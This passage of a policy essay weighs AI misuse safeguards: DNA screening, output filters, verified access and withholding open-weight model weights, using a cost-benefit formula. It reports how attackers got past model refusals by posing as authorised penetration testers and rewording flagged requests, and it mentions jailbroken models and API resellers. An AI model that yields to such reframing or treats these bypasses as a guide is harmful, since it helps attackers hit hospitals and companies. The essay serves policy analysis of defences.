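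Screening services can respond by testing themselves against AI-designed sequences, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to authorise NIST to run such tests. Developers of design models can also help by watermarking what their models produce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a trial version of a Google DeepMind watermark that marks AI-designed proteins without making them work less well. A DNA supplier could use a watermark to recognise that a sequence came from a particular tool. But someone trying to avoid attention would use a model without one, so a sequence with no watermark could still be AI-designed.

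Developers could also offer the most capable design models only through hosted access, with checks on users. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) reports that Epoch AI examined 1,196 biological AI models and found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of them. Many of the others may not need safeguards, since a model that predicts crop yields, for example, would be of little use to a terrorist. Requiring identity checks for every biological model would burden thousands of researchers for little benefit. Restricting only the few that can design parts of dangerous viruses or toxins would be easier to defend, though people who have already downloaded a model's weights would still have them.

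Governments have mostly limited themselves to monitoring. The EU proposal would set up an advisory group to monitor risks that include biological AI models. The White House's July policy on dangerous research also calls for monitoring AI risks, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The Star reports that British ministers were considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities that hold large collections of genetic data. Restricting that data could slow the development of dangerous models, but also medical research.

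### When a computer is enough

Cyberattacks need far fewer materials than biological attacks. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a target, and nearly everyone has the first two. A model's answer in biology is a plan that someone must still carry out with cells and chemicals, but in cybersecurity it may be a finished program, which an agent can run and correct when it fails. Mythos Preview did both in Anthropic's tests, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 can also build working attacks.

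No supplier plays the role in cyberattacks that DNA companies play in biology. Cloud companies can check who rents their computers, which may hinder attackers who need a lot of computing power. But many attacks run on an ordinary computer, and criminals can use computers they have already broken into. Because there are fewer other safeguards between the model and the harm, cybersecurity depends more than biology does on restricting a model's answers, users and weights.

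Targets have more control in cybersecurity than in biology. A hospital can install a patch that makes a particular attack useless, keep its medical devices on a separate network and store backups where an intruder can't reach them. Defending people against a pathogen is slower, because a vaccine takes months or years to develop and distribute. The closest equivalent to screening DNA orders may be helping hospitals and other likely targets install patches faster, since that protects them whichever model the attacker used.

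## Whether to filter answers when the same capability can be downloaded

Unlike a software patch, a filter on a hosted model's answers protects a hospital only from attackers who rely on that model. If attackers can download an equally capable model, or rent one from someone who has, the filter may do little except hinder honest users.

### The futility objection

Two weeks after the order that took Fable 5 offline, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) argued that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models and that the safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. Uren called keeping dangerous models away from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk.

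In the terms of Feinberg's weighing of risks, the objection runs like this:

1. A restriction on information needs to make serious harm less likely.
2. People who are determined to cause harm will try another model if the first one refuses.
3. Another model with the same ability is public.
4. A filter on the first model therefore leaves harm about as likely as before.
5. It still blocks honest users, so it does more harm than good.

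Honest users may find it harder than criminals to switch to a downloadable model. A hospital's security team, for example, may need permission to install a Chinese open-weight model. Critics also argue that filters give false reassurance, since a legislature that thinks AI companies have dealt with hacking may put off paying for better defences.

The reasoning is sound if steps 2 and 3 are true, which depends on who the attackers are, what they want from the model and how good the alternatives are at the time.

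### What attackers used in 2026

In early 2026, most criminals who wanted to stop using hosted models hadn't managed to do so. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes forums where people hoped to run uncensored models on their own machines, to avoid account bans and keep their work private. They put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. One seller of attack tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". In a test by the makers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security tool, commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, for about three cents per flaw, while local models' code was often broken.

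Many hackers kept using hosted models and lied to them. Uren describes a report by OALABS Research on a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was doing authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request more mildly and got his answer. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of an article in *WIRED*, describes four groups that attacked targets in Latin America and elsewhere between May and August. They mostly used Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, and also often posed as authorised testers.

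These hackers got through filters, which is a different problem from people switching to a downloadable model. A provider can respond to a bypass with a better classifier or an identity check, but it can't restrict a model that someone else has published. The Addis Ababa case is also weak evidence about what strict filters can do, because Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out before Fable 5's much stricter cybersecurity classifiers.

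Evidence of substitution became stronger later in the year. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating work to AI. In November, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks by AI agents. They had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the officials attributed the attackers' speed and low costs to their use of attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security testers originally designed this software, which guides a model through the many steps of a break-in.

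Johnson also quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who said the safeguards on older open models were easy to overcome, if necessary by starting a new session and trying again. In one attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, the hacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

The clearest evidence for step 3 came in December, when AISI tested models on simulated company networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did as well as Mythos 5. The open model refused none of the tasks, even without a jailbreak, and each successful attack cost about $42.

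The resellers in the NCSC's warning weaken verified access more than they weaken filtering. A reseller passes its customers' requests to a hosted model through its own accounts, so the provider doesn't know who is asking, but the provider's classifiers still check the words. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a grey market of such proxies, called "transfer stations", which Chinese developers used to evade American companies' geographic limits. Even some supposedly independent criminal models depend on hosted ones. Google gives the example of Xanthorox, an underground service that relies partly on jailbroken commercial models.

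Nobody has measured what share of blocked attackers switch. The NCSC's warning describes two routes but doesn't say how many attackers take each. Providers see only the misuse on their own services, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid monitoring. CrowdStrike could study its four groups because they had left their servers open to anyone, so its sample leaves out careful hackers. Still, for ordinary cyberattacks, switching was probably difficult in January and much easier by December.

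### Casual and impulsive misuse

The objection is about determined attackers, but some people give up when a harmful act becomes slightly harder. In 1963, household gas accounted for over 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then gradually removed the carbon monoxide from it for reasons unrelated to suicide. By 1975 the annual number of suicides had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693, according to Clarke and Mayhew's *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988). Other methods remained available, but many people evidently didn't turn to them.

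A ransomware gang is much more persistent than a person in a passing crisis, but having to switch tools still hinders it. In the same newsletter, Uren reviews police operations against criminal software. Police disrupted one such program, Bumblebee, in May 2024, and it was back by October. But the security company Proofpoint found that takedowns made criminals spend time rebuilding their methods and made them less willing to trust each other. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn, because it has to be repeated, and thinks the police should continue.

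The best reason to treat AI filters differently from police takedowns is that filters also burden programmers and biologists, while takedowns mostly burden criminals. When the same capability can be downloaded, making misuse harder is therefore a good reason to block requests that hardly any honest person makes, but a poor reason to block a wide margin of other requests as well.

Filtering also adds little friction if people can get past it by lying about why they want an answer. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot test in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Models answered 17% of requests when testers stated an intention to cause harm, and 42% when testers kept the technical content the same but said it was for research.

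Some dangerous people still use hosted chatbots, even though they could download open-weight models. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* covers a study based on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, whose factions had used AI for weapons support and tactical planning. The German broadcaster DW reports that researchers saw extremists splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions and sharing ways to get the answers they wanted.

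An older form of the futility objection holds that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. Tech Against Terrorism checked this by having software run equivalent searches and collect what a competent person would find in a comparable time. Of the 27 models tested, 15 gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosives that went beyond what the searches found. This suggests that a search engine is an incomplete substitute. But 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, which suggests that some of the better substitutes are already public. The test graded only written answers, and the trial with novices found that better instructions don't always lead to success in a laboratory.

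### A few months' lead

A filter can also be useful while open models lack the ability it blocks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and by December AISI had found an open model that matched it in one kind of hacking test, so its lead in that kind of hacking lasted six months at most. A person blocked by Fable 5 could not have downloaded an equivalent for at least part of that time.

This reply works only for abilities unique to the leading models. Uren is probably right that most everyday hacking doesn't need such abilities. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers the NCSC observed were exploiting no new weaknesses. Blocking routine scans on the newest model would have done little to stop them. Defenders might have gained time from a block on finding flaws that no other model could find.

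The reply also gets weaker over time. If Kimi K3.1 Pro now does a task without refusing, Anthropic has less reason to block that task than it had in June. It still has some reason, because matching a model on simulated networks doesn't mean matching it at everything, and the largest open models need expensive hardware. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) is too big for anyone to run at home. But a company can rent the hardware and sell access to the model, so size is a temporary obstacle.

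Providers may be able to extend their lead over open models a little by limiting bulk queries, if open models are trained partly on the outputs of hosted ones. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers, including Kimi's maker Moonshot, took billions of tokens from American models to train their own.

### Refusing to take part

Suppose a user asks for ransomware to lock a named hospital's records, and three open models would write it. Many people would still think the provider should refuse. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this reaction in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can have a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly.

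If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this left out people's special responsibility for what they themselves do, which he considered important. Someone who must drop their deepest commitments whenever other people's choices make that useful loses their integrity, in the sense that their actions no longer come from their own convictions. But Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a second example, soldiers will kill twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other nineteen. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot.

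Writers on complicity reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. He argues that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally join in, even if it would have happened without them. An AI company doesn't join in its customers' crimes in this sense, because it doesn't want them to succeed. But in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that knowingly contributing to a wrong can be enough for blame, and that the degree of blame depends on factors such as how bad the wrong is and how much the contribution matters.

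This reply succeeds for the ransomware request, because the provider knows what the user wants and no honest person loses anything if it refuses. It is a much weaker defence of blocking a request that 999 penetration testers and one thief send in the same words. The provider doesn't know that it is helping a thief, and refusing would deny help to 999 other people just so that it avoids assisting him. The consequences of George's refusal, by contrast, would fall on him and his family.

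Integrity is also an odd thing to claim for a company, although the engineers who work there can claim it. It can't justify a law that orders every provider to refuse, because a government that passes such a law isn't itself declining to take part in anything. The government has to show that the law prevents harm.

### What a provider can see

People who use a hosted model leave records of what they asked, unlike people who run an open model on their own hardware. These records can expose misuse and help a company warn victims and give evidence to the police. They also make misuse harder. On the forums that Check Point Research studied, users complained that new jailbreaks were expensive to develop because providers eventually closed the accounts involved.

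This is a good argument for hosting and monitoring a model, but it may count against filtering. If a strict filter would drive a hacker to an open model, the provider can keep monitoring him only by answering his questions, which helps him. Investigators sometimes accept this trade-off briefly with a known suspect, but a company can't sensibly answer every hacker in the hope of catching some later.

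Records are also of little use if nobody reads them well. OpenAI and Anthropic each had part of the Addis Ababa hacker's history, but the OALABS account comes from files, including his CV, that he left on a server he had broken into.

### A simple sum

A formula makes it easier to see how much depends on substitution:

Benefit = A × e × (1 − s) × q × L

Here A is the number of would-be attackers who ask the model for help, e is the share of them the filter stops, and s is the share of those stopped who get equivalent help elsewhere. The model's help would raise each attacker's chance of success by q, and a successful attack causes a loss of L.

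Take some invented values for one year: 100 attackers, a filter that stops 90% of them, an added chance of success of 1 in 1,000, and a loss of $10 billion. If nobody substitutes, the benefit is

100 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.001 × $10 billion = $900 million

If 95% substitute, it falls to $45 million. Now suppose that the filter wrongly blocks ten million requests in the year and that each mistake costs the user $5 in wasted time. The total cost is $50 million. The filter is well worth having if nobody can switch, and slightly worse than nothing if 95% can. The answer changes when

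1 − s = 50 ÷ 900, or s ≈ 0.944

On these values, the futility objection holds only if nearly every blocked attacker finds an equivalent. Under other guesses, the share required is much lower. If q is ten times smaller, the benefit starts at $90 million and the filter stops being worthwhile once 44% of attackers switch. The studies of uplift are far too imprecise to rule out an error of that size.

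The formula also treats a substitute as either equivalent or useless. Suppose instead that 95% of blocked attackers switch to a model that gives them 80% of the uplift. The filter then removes all of the uplift from 5% of them and a fifth of it from the rest, or 24% overall. Its benefit is $216 million, over four times its cost. A short lead over downloadable models can therefore justify a filter even when nearly everyone switches, provided the filtered model is more useful than the substitute for the crime in question.

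### The same sum for weights and verified access

Withholding a model's weights prevents nothing by itself if the hosted version answers every question. Publishing the weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards, should therefore be compared with withholding them and filtering the hosted model. Suppose withholding the weights costs 50,000 organisations $4,000 each because they can't run their own copies. This adds $200 million to the $50 million cost of the filter.

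Verified access keeps the filter for the general public but lets professionals bypass it if they pass a check. Suppose this prevents 80% of the wrongful blocks, leaving two million at a total cost of $10 million. Verification also costs 200,000 people $50 each in time and privacy, which adds another $10 million. Some criminals will steal or rent verified accounts, so the share stopped falls from 90% to 85%.

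| | Filter for everyone | Filter with verified access | Withheld weights and a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit if nobody substitutes | $900 million | $850 million | $900 million |
| Benefit if 95% substitute | $45 million | $42.5 million | $45 million |
| Cost to lawful users | $50 million | $20 million | $250 million |
| Share substituting at which benefit equals cost | 94% | 98% | 72% |

The first two columns assume that the company would keep its weights private anyway, for commercial reasons. The last column includes what the public loses when the company keeps them private for safety.

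Verified access is the best option here because it removes most of the cost and only a little of the benefit. This holds only if vetting is quick and resale is rare. If resellers let half of the attackers through, the benefit at 95% substitution would be only $25 million, which would barely exceed the cost of verification. Withholding weights is the first measure to stop being worthwhile as open models catch up. It would be more worthwhile in the months after a breakthrough, when s is low and a release would be permanent.

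### What the sum leaves out

Adding up costs and benefits in dollars ignores rights. It counts a scientist's unanswered question as a $5 loss, whether the question is about a programming error or how an epidemic spreads. The same method could justify suppressing a political argument if enough money were at stake, which Scanlon's theories were meant to prevent. Huemer would similarly object that a government may not impose a serious loss on one person merely because others gain more. These objections are strongest when a filter keeps people from understanding a subject, as Fable 5's first biology classifier did, and weakest when it keeps them from getting a finished weapon.

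An average loss also doesn't show how bad the worst cases could be. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. If a successful attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $10 trillion, as a bad pandemic might, the average loss would double to about $20 billion, and the filter would be worthwhile until 97% of attackers switched. But nobody knows the real probability, so it is better to keep a separate, stricter rule for the few subjects where such a disaster is plausible than to use that risk to justify filtering everything.

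The sum also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. If a thousand virologists receive a tenth of the ten million wrongful blocks, each is blocked a thousand times and loses $5,000, while most users lose nothing.

Filters can also do harm by giving false reassurance, though this harm is hard to measure. According to the NCSC officials, good security practice would prevent nearly every attack they had seen. A hospital that postponed security work because AI companies had promised to stop hackers could suffer more harm than the filter prevented. This is a reason for companies to be frank about how little a filter does against someone with another model. It is only a weak reason to remove the filter, since a hospital can improve its security while the filter stays in place.

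### Restricting weights when less would do

People who accept the futility objection may conclude that releasing the weights was the mistake and that governments should forbid the next release. A ban can go too far if a milder measure would work, since under the *Oakes* test a restriction should impair freedom as little as possible. But trained refusals can't replace withholding the weights of a model that writes new exploits, because users can remove the refusals.

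Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that a government should block a model's release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move access to another country. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparably widespread, which excludes fraud. Otherwise he would permit publication and regulate each company for what it controls, much as the law sets separate rules for car makers, drivers and bars.

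Both conditions are sensible, and the second is the futility objection applied to weights. Barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which US officials had reportedly considered, would fail the second condition as a way to prevent misuse, because criminals would keep their copies. The demand for clear evidence is the weak point, since evidence of danger may appear only after a model's release, which nobody can reverse. A delay of a few weeks for outside testing needs much less proof than a permanent ban, and a government can end it if the tests find nothing.

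Other measures fall between a ban and an unrestricted release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject the choice between fully open and fully closed models, and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends controlling specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. For biology, a developer could publish a model trained on filtered data and host one trained on the full data for verified scientists, which would keep s low for the capabilities that matter. Filtering the training data helps much less with cybersecurity.

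Governments could also regulate the companies that host open-weight models. Few people can run the largest models themselves, so many use them through a hosting company, which can run a classifier, check identities and close accounts just as Anthropic can. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends extending safety obligations to these companies. Such a rule wouldn't reach attackers with enough hardware to run the models themselves, or customers of hosts in countries that didn't enforce it. But it would restore some barriers to misuse for other customers, without restricting a hospital that runs the same model on its own machines.
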